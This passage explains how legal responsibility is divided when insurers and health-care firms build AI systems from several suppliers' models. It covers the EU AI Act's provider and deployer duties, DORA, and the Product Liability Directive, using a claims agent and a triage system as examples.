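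The number of suppliers matters more for responsibility than the number of models, although modular designs make it easier to add suppliers. An insurer can rent a large and a small model from the same laboratory and deal with only one supplier. A monolithic agent can involve several companies if one makes the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application.

Giving a person the final decision may also assign responsibility to the wrong party. Percy and d'Avila Garcez warn that people who supervise automated systems are often blamed when they lack the means to intervene. An employee who has two minutes to approve each claim and sees only the extracted date can't be expected to notice that the police report contained two dates.

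### The law in insurance and health care

European law handles divided responsibility mainly by giving duties to the company that provides or uses the complete system. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a provider is an organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that builds a claims agent from rented models and uses it is normally both. The laboratory that developed a general-purpose model remains that model's provider and must give documentation to companies that build on it.

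The Act's strictest duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk. These include assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and deciding which emergency patients need treatment first. Handling car insurance claims isn't on the list, so the claims agent in the example probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

A provider of a high-risk system must document how the components feed into one another, which outside models it used and how it changed them. A modular design has more components and connections to document. The system must record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a component, specifying the information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless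 the component is a general-purpose model. The supplier of a free specialist model may therefore have no duty to help a hospital software company that builds on it.

The provider also has to have the system reassessed if replacing a model affects whether the system meets the requirements and the change wasn't part of the original assessment. This applies both to replacing a specialist model and to moving to a new version of a single large model.

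Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing and emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Banks and insurers already have related duties, whether or not their AI counts as high-risk. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they remain fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they use outside technology services, and they must keep a register of those contracts. An insurer therefore can't avoid its duties to the supervisor by showing that the extractor's supplier made the mistake. The Act also requires financial companies to consider the risk of depending on a supplier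 they can't easily replace, which is an argument against running every step of an important process on one company's model.

In health care, a mistake can injure someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective component makes a triage system harm a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker of the whole system or the maker of the component. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the patient shows that it is likely. The patient doesn't have to work out first which of several models failed. Detailed logs of each model's inputs and outputs would help the companies settle how to share the cost afterward. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses,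 so it wouldn't help a driver whose insurer wrongly refused a claim.
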